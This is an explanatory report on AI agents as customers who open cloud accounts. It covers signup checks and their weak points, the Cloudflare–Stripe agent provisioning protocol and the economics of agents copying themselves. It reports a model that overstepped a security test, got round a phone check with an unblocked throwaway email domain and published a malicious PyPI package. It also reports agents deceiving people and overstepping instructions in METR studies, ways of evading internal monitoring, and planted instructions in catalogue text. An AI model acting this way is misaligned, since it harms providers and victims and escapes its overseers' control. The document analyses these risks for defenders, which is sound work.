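# Autonomous AI agents as customers who rent compute and open accounts

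## How a cloud account is opened, and what the checks assume

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. By 2026 some agents had become customers in their own right, or nearly so. They opened accounts, rented servers, registered domain names and paid for these services, usually because a person or organisation had asked them to. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and is responsible for what the agent does. Providers are the companies that sell computing, hosting, databases, domains or similar services over the internet.

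Providers designed their signup pages for people, and most of the checks on them are older than AI agents. Providers usually ask for something that an honest customer already has and that a fraudster would need to buy or fake many times over, such as a phone number, a working bank card, a few minutes of attention, or sometimes a face that matches an identity document. How scarce these things are for an agent varies from step to step.

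### Ten minutes at the signup page

A developer who wants to rent a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, first needs an account. AWS's *Module 1*, a tutorial for new customers, estimates that opening one takes ten minutes. She enters her email address and the code AWS sends there, sets a password, fills in her contact details, accepts a contract, adds a card, solves a puzzle and types in a second code she receives by phone. AWS normally activates the account within minutes, though it warns that this can take up to 24 hours.

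The email code proves little more than that she can read mail at that address. It catches typing errors and people who sign up with someone else's address. Email addresses are easy to get, although some email companies require a phone number and some sites refuse addresses from throwaway services. An email check is therefore about as strict as the sign-up process at the least careful email company whose addresses the site accepts.

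A phone number is harder to get, since it normally comes with a SIM card that somebody has bought. But vendors with racks of SIM cards will receive a verification text and pass on the code for a fee. Researchers tracked these fees for a year, to July 2025. The average, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, compared with $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These averages cover more than 500 platforms and are not specific to cloud providers. The codes are also unreliable. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference depended on whether the vendor used virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block,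 or physical SIM cards, which look like any other customer's.

A phone check in effect adds a small cost to each account. A fraudster opening ten thousand fake accounts will notice that cost, but the check does very little to stop an AI agent that needs only one account and has a dollar to spend.

Before AWS sends the phone code, the developer may have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people should find easy and programs hard. The provider assumes that a person has to spend time at the screen for every account. The AWS tutorial shows a distorted-text puzzle, the type that AI models solve best. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, and four transcribed distorted text correctly every time. The best model overall, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across the ten types on a clean page and 79% when irrelevant or misleading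 content surrounded the puzzle.

The researchers then tightened the rules for eight of the types, counting a right answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with actually working through the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 45%. Those models are several releases old, and the rules were a simplified version of what large websites run, so the exact figures will not carry over. But stronger models can still get stuck. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a press account of a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. Asked to pick the odd one out from a row of shapes, the model went over the same images for so long that the challenge expired. That is a single transcript, which is too little to base a security policy on. Even a CAPTCHA that stops agents doesn't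 help distinguish one that a customer has sent from one that nobody has sent, because it will probably stop both.

When a developer opens a cloud account, the provider's checks rely mostly on a payment card. AWS places a small hold on the card and requires the billing address to match the one on file at the developer's bank. Microsoft asks customers of Azure, its cloud service, for a phone number and a card that is not prepaid, which it says it uses to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots". Google Cloud also cites identity and fraud as reasons for requesting a payment method, and in some countries it may verify the customer's bank account as well.

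The cloud company can do all this without checking a passport because it relies on the bank, which had to identify the cardholder before issuing the card. That is presumably why Microsoft excludes prepaid cards, which shops in many countries sell for cash. A successful hold shows that the card works and that a bank has identified its owner, but not who is using it. An agent with its principal's card number passes as easily as the principal would, and so does a thief, until the owner checks the statement. Microsoft's phrase may well be right about the account holder even when a bot operates the account.

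Accepting the AWS Customer Agreement takes one click and keeps nobody out. The contract matters later, when something has gone wrong and the company wants a party to bill, sue or cut off. An agent has no legal personality, so its click binds either its principal or no one. The code-hosting company GitHub is more explicit about this than most. Its April 2026 terms require a human to create every account and forbid registration by bots. GitHub does permit "machine accounts" that perform only automated tasks, if an individual human accepts the terms on the account's behalf, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. The owner remains responsible even when several people direct the account.

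The developer's new account works, but with limits. AWS sets quotas on what a new customer can use. It says these help customers build up activity gradually and avoid a large bill after a sudden spike. Google Cloud gives trial customers $300 of credit for 90 days. During the trial they cannot add GPUs (the chips most AI models run on) or request a higher quota, and they may not mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft offers new customers a one-time credit of $200 for 30 days.

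These limits contain the damage when the earlier checks have failed. A fraudster with a stolen card gets a small machine first, and may have to look like a paying customer for a while before getting a large one. The card may stop working during that time. The delay hinders an agent with a valid card very little. At Google Cloud, upgrading to a paid account lifts the trial's ban on GPUs.

The developer will probably create an API token before she does much real work. This is a secret string that lets a program use the account without a person logging in. (AWS calls its version an access key.) Programs have run cloud accounts this way for many years. AWS cannot tell from the token alone whether a request came from an employee, a script or an AI agent. Every test of whether a human is present took place before this point, so a person can pass those tests and then give the token to an agent.

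The remaining check is abuse detection, the automated and human screening that providers use to find fraudulent or harmful accounts. Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* allow the company to suspend a customer if it believes "for any reason" that the customer is using the service for a prohibited purpose. A provider can also ask for more proof of identity. Google Workspace's *Verify your payment information*, which concerns Google's office software, says Google may ask for a government-issued photo ID of the account's administrator or the card's owner, together with a card or bank statement. The photo ID is the hard part to supply, but the provider asks for it only if a person or an automated system flags the account. Screening works best when misuse looks different from ordinary use, as with a burst of new machines, complaints from victims or a disputed charge, whereas an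 agent that quietly runs one server and pays for it looks like a good customer.

### Who has to ask

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a procedure a business uses to establish who its customer is, usually from identity documents. The law requires banks to carry out these checks. In the United States, for example, a bank must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account, and must take steps to verify them. Most cloud providers have no such duty and choose how much to ask. They have a commercial reason to ask for little, since each extra step loses some honest customers, and the card check already gives them part of the benefit of the KYC done by the bank that issued the card, at almost no cost.

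AWS requires customers with an Indian billing or contact address to complete a verification step and state the account's main purpose. A reply in *Unable to start free trail*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, mentions identity checks that "Indian cybersecurity regulations" require. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

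Outside such rules, checks vary by provider, and a customer rejected by one can try another. This matters more for agents than for people, because an agent with a task to finish may work through a long list of providers, when a person would often give up after failing a check.

### Three kinds of agent customer

How well the checks work depends a good deal on who stands behind the agent. There are three situations:

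1. The agent acts with a person's permission.
2. The agent has a principal but goes beyond what the principal allowed.
3. The agent has no answerable principal.

Agents are easiest to handle when they act with a person's permission. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, began to let coding agents open accounts for people already signed in to the payments company Stripe. The person accepts the terms. Stripe supplies a payment token in place of card details, so Cloudflare can charge the customer without the agent seeing the card number. By default, Stripe also limits the agent to $100 a month at any one provider. Nearly every check described above still works here, because a real cardholder has agreed to a contract and Cloudflare can reach that person. A CAPTCHA would be the exception, because it would block a customer Cloudflare wants.

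The problem is worse when an agent exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three cases in which one of the company's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It set out to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To do that it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number that cost money (passage quoted in Willison, 2026).

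The model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, without success. The phone check stopped it for a time because it had no money. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model then got around the check by finding a free disposable email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked. It registered, published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic discovered the incident afterwards in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts.

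The instructions never stated which systems were in scope, so how far the model exceeded its permission is debatable. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller review, it concluded that the model had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

An agent may have no principal who can be held responsible for it. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, tells it to keep itself running, and walks away without leaving a name. AWS, Microsoft and Google would most likely reject this agent when they asked for a payment card, but a small hosting company that takes stablecoins and requires only an email address would not. The contract would then bind nobody the host can find, and no bank would have vouched for the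 payer. Two controls would remain. The agent can spend only what is in the wallet unless it earns more, and the host can switch off the server if it notices harm, even without knowing who is behind the account. Although the programmer exists, the host cannot distinguish this case from one in which the agent has no owner.

Four questions are useful for comparing real cases:

- Whom did anyone identify? The provider need not have done it. A bank's knowledge of a cardholder counts, and so does an attestation, a statement by one company to another that it knows who a user is.
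- What limited the spending? A spending cap stops the charges at a set amount, while an alert only reports them. An empty wallet is also a limit, if not one that anybody chose.
- Who noticed trouble, and how soon? It might be the provider, the principal, a victim, or the company that runs the AI model.
- Whom could an investigator trace? Attribution, meaning the tracing of an action on the internet to the agent that took it and to its principal, does not always depend on the signup record. In the PyPI case a throwaway email address would have led an outsider almost nowhere. Anthropic could connect the account to its own model because it had kept the transcripts.

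## Autonomous replication: why it matters who can rent a server

In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains the money and computing it needs to run and copy itself without human help. An agent that rents one server and pays its bill gives people little reason to worry. But if it can also pay for a second server and start a copy of itself there, and the copy can do the same, switching off one machine would no longer stop it, and there might be no owner to call. In nearly every version of this scenario, the system needs an account with someone at some point, so people who worry about replication also take an interest in signup checks.

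### From one copy to many

A replicating system has to manage five things, and most of them lead to a signup page sooner or later:

1. It needs a model. That means either the files that make up an AI model, known as its weights, or access to a model that a company runs. Anyone can download published weights, often without an account. Buying access takes an account with the seller and a way to pay.
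2. It needs an income. Freelance sites, exchanges and banks all require accounts. Cryptocurrency is the exception, because software can create a wallet without asking anyone.
3. It needs computing, which means a hosting account. An ordinary server is enough if the model runs elsewhere. A system that runs its own model needs GPUs.
4. It has to stay online. The bills keep coming, and the host, the payment company or the seller of the model may close the account at any time. Each closure sends the system back to a signup page.
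5. To grow, each copy must bring in more than it costs, and the surplus must pay for the next one. Several copies can share an account for a while, but then a single closure removes them all. Spreading the risk means opening more accounts.

An agent that breaks into other people's servers or uses a stolen login can skip most of these checks because it never has to sign up. Stricter identity checks would, if anything, make theft more attractive.

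The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in its December 2025 trends report that models were improving quickly at simplified versions of the tasks needed for autonomous replication. Agents opened accounts without being asked in a UK test in July 2026, but paying for an account indefinitely is much harder than opening one.

### Running its own model

In the older form of the worry, an AI system would first have had to steal its model's weights by copying them out of the developer's data centre. The most capable models were closed, meaning that the developer kept the weights and sold only access.

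Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, have removed that step for any system that can manage without the very best model. On 3 December 2026 the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with the first publicly released closed model to reach the same score on a common index. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. By the same measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

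AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, so the real gap could be wider. For replication, though, the size of the gap matters less than what the models can do. If a closed model can earn enough to cover its costs in spring, an open-weight model can probably do the same by autumn, and no company can withdraw weights people have already downloaded.

Running such a model is expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 19 of them, or in practice three standard servers with eight each. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions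 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price per GPU at $2.74 an hour, based on an index of actual rentals, and the median advertised rate at $3.53. At the lower price, 24 GPUs cost nearly $1,600 a day.

Three such servers could run many agents at once, so the cost per agent might be modest. But the first agent would have to pay the full $1,600 a day, probably from a new account, and new accounts have quotas. A smaller model would fit on a single GPU, but smaller models tend to be worse at long, complicated tasks, and most work that would earn enough to cover the rent is probably of that kind.

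### Copying the instructions and renting the model

A much cheaper way to make a copy leaves the model where it is. *Personality self-replicators* (eggsyntax, March 2026) describes how this could work with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that turns a language model into a long-running agent. Eggsyntax, a pseudonymous writer on an AI safety research forum, calls an agent that spreads this way a personality self-replicator.

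OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that contain each agent's instructions, character and memory. The rest of the software is free to download, and the model stays with the company that sells access to it, so copying an agent means copying its text files. Even an agent with a long history might have only a megabyte of text, about a millionth of the size of a large model's weights, and could upload it in roughly a second.

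In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies its files across and starts the new instance. Two agents with the same character and much the same goals are now running.

BobClaw has not had to open an account to make this copy. Alice already has one with DigitalOcean and presumably another with the model provider, and both companies bill her. If the copy became a nuisance, either company could contact her and she could delete it. Signing up for an account becomes an obstacle only if the agent has to keep running after Alice stops wanting it or paying for it.

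A small agent could run on free hosting for a time, but eventually it would need money. eggsyntax lists experiments in which agents have tried to support themselves through odd jobs, prediction markets and new cryptocurrencies. Many failed and some succeeded, though it is hard to tell success from advertising in this area. Some people would also help agents on purpose, such as the maker of Automaton, a 2026 project whose agents pay for servers in stablecoins without an identity check.

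An agent of this kind depends on more companies than a system that runs its own model, and each of those companies could cut it off. The host can delete the server if somebody finds it. The model's supplier can refuse to serve the agent, though the agent might then switch to another. Banks can easily block a card, but a cryptocurrency is harder to block, and the essay leaves open how hard. Someone might also find a security flaw in the agent software and use it to disable the copies.

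*Personality self-replicators* bases its advice on these dependencies. It recommends that hosts watch for servers that make frequent calls to AI models, that AI companies work out how to recognise requests from self-replicating agents, and that payment firms consider when to demand stricter identity checks. But many ordinary business servers also call AI models frequently, and the essay acknowledges that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very challenging.

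The damage eggsyntax expects, such as scams, spam and wasted computing, is closer to that of computer viruses than to a catastrophe. But viruses can be hard to get rid of. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries acted together against Emotet, a well-known piece of malware, seizing servers and making arrests, but it was spreading again within a year.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose each copy of such an agent earns $60 a day, costs $48 a day to run, and costs $120 to start. Nobody has measured these numbers. They only illustrate how earnings, running costs and startup costs are related.

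The running cost of $48 a day is at least possible. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price for access to its model as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At those prices, $46 a day buys 13 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, which leaves $2 a day for a small server. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much, which this agent could not afford. The $120 covers the new copy's first two days, plus $24 for signup fees and failed attempts.

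Each copy clears $12 a day, which is a tenth of the price of a new one. If the copies pool their savings, their number can grow by 10% a day. Providers, meanwhile, find and close some share of the accounts every day. So, roughly:

daily growth = (income − running cost) ÷ start-up cost − share of accounts closed

If providers close 5% of accounts a day, the number of copies grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. If they close 12%, the number shrinks by 2% a day. At 10% it holds steady, because copies then last ten days on average, which is how long each one takes to save the $120 for its replacement.

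| Accounts closed per day | Average life of a copy | Savings over that life | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | unlimited | doubles in about 7 days |
| 5% | 20 days | $240 | doubles in about 14 days |
| 10% | 10 days | $120 | stays level |
| 12% | about 8 days | $100 | halves in about 34 days |

The copies die out even if providers close only 12% of the accounts each day. An imperfect check can therefore matter a good deal, provided it moves the total past the point where the copies start to decline in number.

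Checks at signup raise the start-up cost. A phone code adds almost nothing to a $120 outlay, but a stricter check might defeat half of all attempts after the agent had spent the money. Each successful start would then cost $240, growth before closures would fall to 5% a day, and closing 5% of accounts a day would be enough to keep their number steady.

The agent's thin profit is just as vulnerable. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of GPU by 17% to 21% from October 2026. If a 20% rise applied to the whole running cost in the example, each copy would make a profit of $2.40 a day instead of $12, and growth before closures would be 2%.

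Income is the least certain number in the calculation. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days and internet access, and was told to make as much money as it could. It made $0 over four runs. Stronger models have come out since, and a replicating system would need only one working method, which every copy could use. But copies doing the same work would compete with each other and push down the price of that work.

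The calculation also treats all providers as alike, which is probably its most misleading feature. If half the copies are at hosts that close 20% of accounts a day and half are at hosts that close 4%, the average is 12%, and at that rate the copies should die out. But if each copy starts new ones at its own host, the total falls for only a few days. The number of copies at the lenient hosts grows by 6% a day, and after eight days there are more copies overall than at the start. A strict provider therefore protects itself but does less to protect everyone else than the average suggests.

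The closure rate may also drop over time even if providers do nothing differently, because an agent can edit its own files and the versions that providers fail to catch are the ones that multiply.

Other omitted factors favour the defenders. Copies resemble each other and may share a wallet or a model supplier, so a company that learns to recognise one could close hundreds of accounts in an afternoon. A small population can also die out by chance. If 5% of accounts close each day, the first copy has about a 40% chance of losing its account before it has saved enough for a second.

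### Can anyone refuse to sell it computing?

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it would be to stop a replicating system from buying compute. Some think this is the easiest step to block. They argue that online crime is difficult to prevent, but a system that has stolen money still has to pay someone for GPUs, and companies and governments can intervene at that point. More copies would also create more activity for someone to notice.

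Others reply that gamers, small firms and data centres in many countries own GPUs, that nobody keeps track of most of them, and that many sellers rent them out with almost no identity check. One participant in this debate had rented three servers with eight H100s each in the previous week, without any check. By the rough arithmetic above, that is about enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In this anecdote, however, a person did the renting. "No identity check" may also mean only that the seller relied on a bank card and asked for no documents. An agent without a card would need a seller that takes cryptocurrency from strangers, and such sellers offer far less computing than the large cloud companies.

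People disagree less about scale. Those who think a complete block is unrealistic accept that governments could shut rogue systems out of most of the world's GPU supply, and they don't claim that such systems could get even 5% of it. They argue that the last few rogue systems might be very hard to eliminate, even with a concerted effort. Checks also become stricter as purchases grow. Renting one server may take a form and a payment, while a long contract for a large cluster generally requires a registered company, a credit check and screening under export rules. Stricter checks on larger purchases seem sensible to me, since a system with a handful of servers is mostly a nuisance.

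Lawful buyers are another obstacle because they can outbid a replicating system for scarce GPUs and charge less for the same work. An agent can work for much less than a person, but a company running the same agent has the same $48 of daily costs and does not keep losing accounts. If competition pushed the daily income in the example down to $50, growth before closures would fall below 2%. A replicating system might then earn more from fraud, where honest firms do not compete.

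A system that tried to improve itself would struggle to keep pace with the leading AI companies because it would have only a tiny fraction of their computing power. This is reassuring only while those companies keep advancing. If they agreed to slow down because the risks had become serious, a system outside anyone's control would not be bound by the agreement. One researcher guessed that having powerful AI systems outside human control could make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

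A personality self-replicator can run on the cheapest server on the market, so most of the argument about GPUs does not apply to it. The company that sells it access to a model is best placed to refuse it service.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company may already have the computing power it needs, without having to open an account or pay. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models for the study.

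METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The opportunity comes from the permissions employees give their agents. An agent that helps a researcher can often use the researcher's tools, including those that start jobs on the company's machines. According to 80,000 Hours, a gap in monitoring at Anthropic could have allowed a small unmonitored setup, enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. Taking the weights would have been harder, since Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access.

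80,000 Hours suggests that an agent might seek extra computing power simply to finish a difficult task, since companies train models to complete their tasks. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people to complete the work or appear to have completed it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

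The agents were also poor at judging how to stay hidden. METR's researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, and collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways of getting around the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which ones worked. The researcher thought a model pursuing anything substantial would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

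Only Anthropic hosted a test of this kind, so there is less evidence about the other three companies' defences. The finding is also about starting a deployment on a company's own machines, and an agent that can do that may be unable to support itself outside the company. METR's assessment covered February and March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the companies have released several stronger models since.

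## Cloudflare and Stripe: accounts opened for a signed-in user

Outside an AI company, an agent usually needs an account with a provider before it can run anything. The Cloudflare service mentioned earlier, which began on 30 April 2026, lets a coding agent get one without a person visiting a signup page. Cloudflare designed the protocol behind it with Stripe. The first product to use the protocol was Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for buying hosting, databases, email and other services that software needs.

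The agent here works for a known person who asked for its help, which should make this case easier. The protocol changes who checks the customer, though, so a company that adopts it has to decide how far to trust another company's login.

### Catalogue, login and payment

The protocol has three parts, which Cloudflare calls discovery, authorization and payment.

For discovery, the agent fetches a catalogue of services with one command. The catalogue combines machine-readable lists supplied by each provider, and Stripe now counts more than 60 providers. If a user asks for a website with a database, the agent picks services from the catalogue, even if she has never heard of the providers.

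The user has already signed in to Stripe, which confirms her identity to Cloudflare. If her email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one during authorization and returns an API token, which Stripe's tool stores for the agent to use.

If the user already has a Cloudflare account, Stripe's attestation is not enough to connect to it. She must also approve the connection through OAuth, a common standard for letting a program into an account without giving it the password. Her browser opens a Cloudflare page, where she logs in and approves the access that Stripe's tool requests. Cloudflare then issues the tool a token, which Cloudflare can later cancel without her having to change her password. A thief with only her Stripe login therefore can't connect to her existing Cloudflare account, although a connection she has already approved stays open until she removes it.

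Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token with each request for a paid service, so neither Cloudflare nor the agent receives the card number. The default spending limit is $100 a month at each provider.

### From an empty project to a live site

A developer who wants a new website on a new domain would go through roughly these steps:

1. She signs in to Stripe. If the tool opens a browser for this, Stripe instructs the agent to stop and wait until she confirms that she has finished.
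2. She tells the agent what to build, which may take only a sentence or two. The agent sets up a project, a folder whose files record the services it adds.
3. The agent writes the site, reads the catalogue and chooses Cloudflare for the hosting and the domain.
4. She accepts Cloudflare's terms. Cloudflare says a human must do this.
5. Cloudflare creates an account. If she already has one, she approves the agent's access to it.
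6. If Stripe has no card on file, the agent asks her to add one.
7. The agent collects the API token, buys the domain and publishes the site.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four human actions: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the main version. The protocol does not require the last, which is a habit of software teams. A card stays on file between projects and a login may too, so on her second project the developer might only have to write the prompt and accept some terms.

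The signed-in user may not have to accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe's tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone, and Stripe's command reference includes it in an example for unattended use. Stripe's instructions for agents, in a copy on Tessl, include the same option in a setup command that the agent runs itself. Whether a human sees Cloudflare's terms therefore depends on how the agent is set up.

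This may make little legal difference. Under Stripe's (2026) developer terms for Projects, a user who obtains a service through the tool accepts the provider's terms by doing so. But the prompt was also one of the few points at which the user would learn that the agent was about to open an account.

### Who checks the customer now

Cloudflare relies on Stripe for customer checks, and Stripe relies partly on the bank. At an ordinary signup page, the provider runs its own checks and relies on a bank for the rest. Stripe may pass the customer's name, email address, Stripe account number and payment token to Cloudflare. A new customer doesn't have to enter a phone code or solve a CAPTCHA at Cloudflare.

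A shop that takes card payments through Stripe has normally gone through a KYC check, because financial rules require it, but a developer who joined only to buy hosting may have told Stripe much less. For users who arrive through another company's platform, Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* lists a legal name, a date of birth and an emailed code as things Stripe might ask for, depending on the country and the type of account. Anyone can make up a name and a date of birth. Paid services still need a working card, so identifying the user probably depends largely on the bank's check of the cardholder, as it does at AWS.

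Cloudflare uses the term "orchestrator" for the platform that vouches for the user and passes on the means of payment. Stripe was the first, but Cloudflare offers the role to "any platform with signed-in users". In Cloudflare's example, a company that sells a coding agent sends Cloudflare a single request when a user needs a domain or storage, and gets back a new account and a token. Cloudflare plays a similar role for PlanetScale, a database company whose products Cloudflare customers can buy through their Cloudflare billing.

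Being signed in can mean very little, because some platforms will sign up anyone with an email address. As with email checks, Cloudflare's identity check would become about as strict as that of the least careful platform it admits. Platforms that want the role have to write to Cloudflare, so its staff presumably look at each one, but the April announcement gave no criteria for choosing them.

Stripe has built a more controlled version for platforms that want to open accounts at many providers. Its Provisioning API is in private preview, so Stripe admits each platform individually. A platform may authenticate its own users, who then may not need Stripe's login and phone code. Stripe tells platforms to get a user's fresh approval before connecting a provider, buying a service or raising a spending limit, and never to let a coding agent call the API directly.

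These are good rules, but Stripe may find them hard to enforce. The platform records each approval in its own database, and Stripe's published sample requests include no proof of approval. If a platform skipped the approval step to make its product feel faster, Stripe would probably find out only when users complained.

A public standard could specify what an orchestrator must check and what its attestation must contain. In April Cloudflare promised to work with Stripe on "a more official specification soon". As of early December, neither company appears to have published one. Stripe is still seeking providers to work with "as we develop the product and integration spec", and it warns platforms in the private preview that the API may change. For now, providers have to apply to Stripe to join the network, although Render, a hosting company in the catalogue, describes the network as an open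 ecosystem that anyone can join.

In May, WorkOS, which sells login software, released a related standard called auth.md, an open protocol for agents that register with a service. Either the agent's identity provider vouches for the user, or the user confirms a code. Cloudflare worked with WorkOS on the launch but has not enabled the protocol for its own accounts. In its own *auth.md*, a notice to agents, Cloudflare asks them not to try the protocol there yet.

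### What a stolen Stripe login is worth

If a thief gets into the developer's Stripe account and there is a card on file, the thief's agent can open accounts in the developer's name at providers where she has none. Stripe applies the $100 monthly limit to each provider separately, so an agent that used 20 providers could spend $2,000 a month. A user who wants to limit the total has to set a limit for each provider so that together they add up to her budget.

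The default limit protects a user from an agent that spends too much, but it does much less to protect providers from a large number of small frauds. If criminals hijacked 500 Stripe accounts and spent the full $100 from each at one host, the host would have provided $50,000 of services in a month that the account owners never ordered, and no account would have gone over its limit. If the criminals used the same accounts at 20 providers, the total would be $1 million. Real losses would almost certainly be lower, because some accounts have no card, owners notice strange charges, and banks and Stripe block suspicious payments.

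Such accounts would also be useful to an agent trying to keep itself running. In the illustration of self-copying agents above, each copy spent $46 a day on model access. At that rate, $100 a month at a company that sells model access would pay for one copy for about two days. The 500 hijacked accounts together would pay for about 36 copies for the whole month, if the thief could keep control of the accounts that long.

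The catalogue has most of the other things an agent would need, including domains, hosting, email and phone services. E2B offers sandboxes, which are isolated machines that can run code for up to 24 hours. In the PyPI case, Claude Mythos 5 got stuck for a time because it could not pay for a phone number. With somebody's Stripe login it might have been able to buy one, though many sites reject the virtual numbers that phone services like these sell.

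The limit may also be easy to raise. The agent can change it with a one-line command in the tool it already uses, and Stripe documents a version that skips the prompts. Stripe describes no separate human confirmation. If there isn't one, an agent that can buy a database can also raise its own limit, and so can a thief. Platforms on the Provisioning API are supposed to ask the user first. It would be sensible to require the same for the command-line tool, and to have the user approve the change somewhere the agent can't reach.

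Stripe stores the credentials for the services a developer has bought, and she can download them to a new computer. Someone with her login could probably do the same and read her customers' data. This may be worse than the spending, and no spending limit would prevent it.

Putting so much behind one login does help defenders. Stripe can see purchases across all the providers, which no host can do alone, so it is more likely to notice that one user has opened 20 accounts in an hour. It can also revoke payment tokens, and its agreement with providers forbids them to use revoked ones.

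Servers may keep running after the payments stop. Stripe warns platforms not to assume that a service shuts down when a customer reaches her limit, and says that removing its connection to a provider may leave the provider's own token working. A scam site bought on the first day could stay online until the host takes it down.

### Careless platforms and misled agents

A careless orchestrator could let a fraudster open accounts without stealing anyone's login. For example, a small coding platform might accept throwaway email addresses and have permission to create Cloudflare accounts. A fraudster could register 10,000 users there, and the platform would vouch for every one of them. The fraudster could not buy much without cards, but free hosting is enough for spam and phishing pages. Cloudflare would know which platform had sent the users and could refuse its requests. That would also cut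 off the platform's honest users, so Cloudflare might hesitate if the platform were large.

Customers can also depend too heavily on the company that opened their account. A commenter quoted by InfoQ recalled that Fly.io, a hosting company, used to create accounts for its users at Sentry, an error-tracking service, and that users could reach those accounts only through Fly.io. Stripe says that Projects puts services in accounts the user owns, which should make it easier to keep using those services if Stripe or another orchestrator is no longer involved.

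Agents can also buy the wrong thing. This seems to have happened in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, where, according to another commenter quoted by InfoQ, the prompt asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc. A spending limit doesn't help with this mistake, since most domains cost far less than $100. Because a registration is hard to undo, the agent would have to show the exact name to a person before paying.

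The limit works better against runaway spending. InfoQ also quotes Patrick Hughes, a developer who described an agent that retries a failing request all night and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. Under the default limit, charges at one provider should stop at $100. Usage might continue, though, because Stripe describes the limit as applying to what it authorises, and each provider decides what happens to the service after that. A host that bills after usage could supply $400 of computing and be able to collect only $100 through the token.

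An attacker could also mislead an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Catalogue entries are one possible place, because providers write their own descriptions and may add notes for language models. Stripe tells platforms to treat this text as untrusted and not to let it trigger purchases or override the agent's instructions. But Stripe's command-line tool can collect the providers' notes into a file for the coding agent to read. Providers have to apply, so an openly hostile one probably won't get into the catalogue, but an attacker might break into an honest provider's systems and change its text. Stripe says in its developer terms that it does not screen or audit providers' services for security.

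### Who bears the loss

If the developer's own agent makes a mistake, she pays. Under Stripe's terms she is responsible for every purchase "as if you had taken the action yourself", including purchases she never authorised and those caused by bugs or hallucinations. The exception is a technical error by Stripe. She also has to declare that she is acting as a business or professional, not as a consumer, so she may lose some legal protection. She has to take any dispute to the provider.

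It's less clear who pays when a thief's agent runs up charges on a user's account. Stripe defines an agent as software that acts as the user's delegate or proxy, and a thief's software doesn't obviously fit that definition. The user has to report unauthorised use immediately, but Stripe doesn't say who bears the losses before she reports it. She would probably dispute the charges with her bank. Each provider is the merchant of record, or legal seller, and sellers usually lose the money when a bank reverses a fraudulent card payment. Cloudflare could then go unpaid for the computing it supplied.

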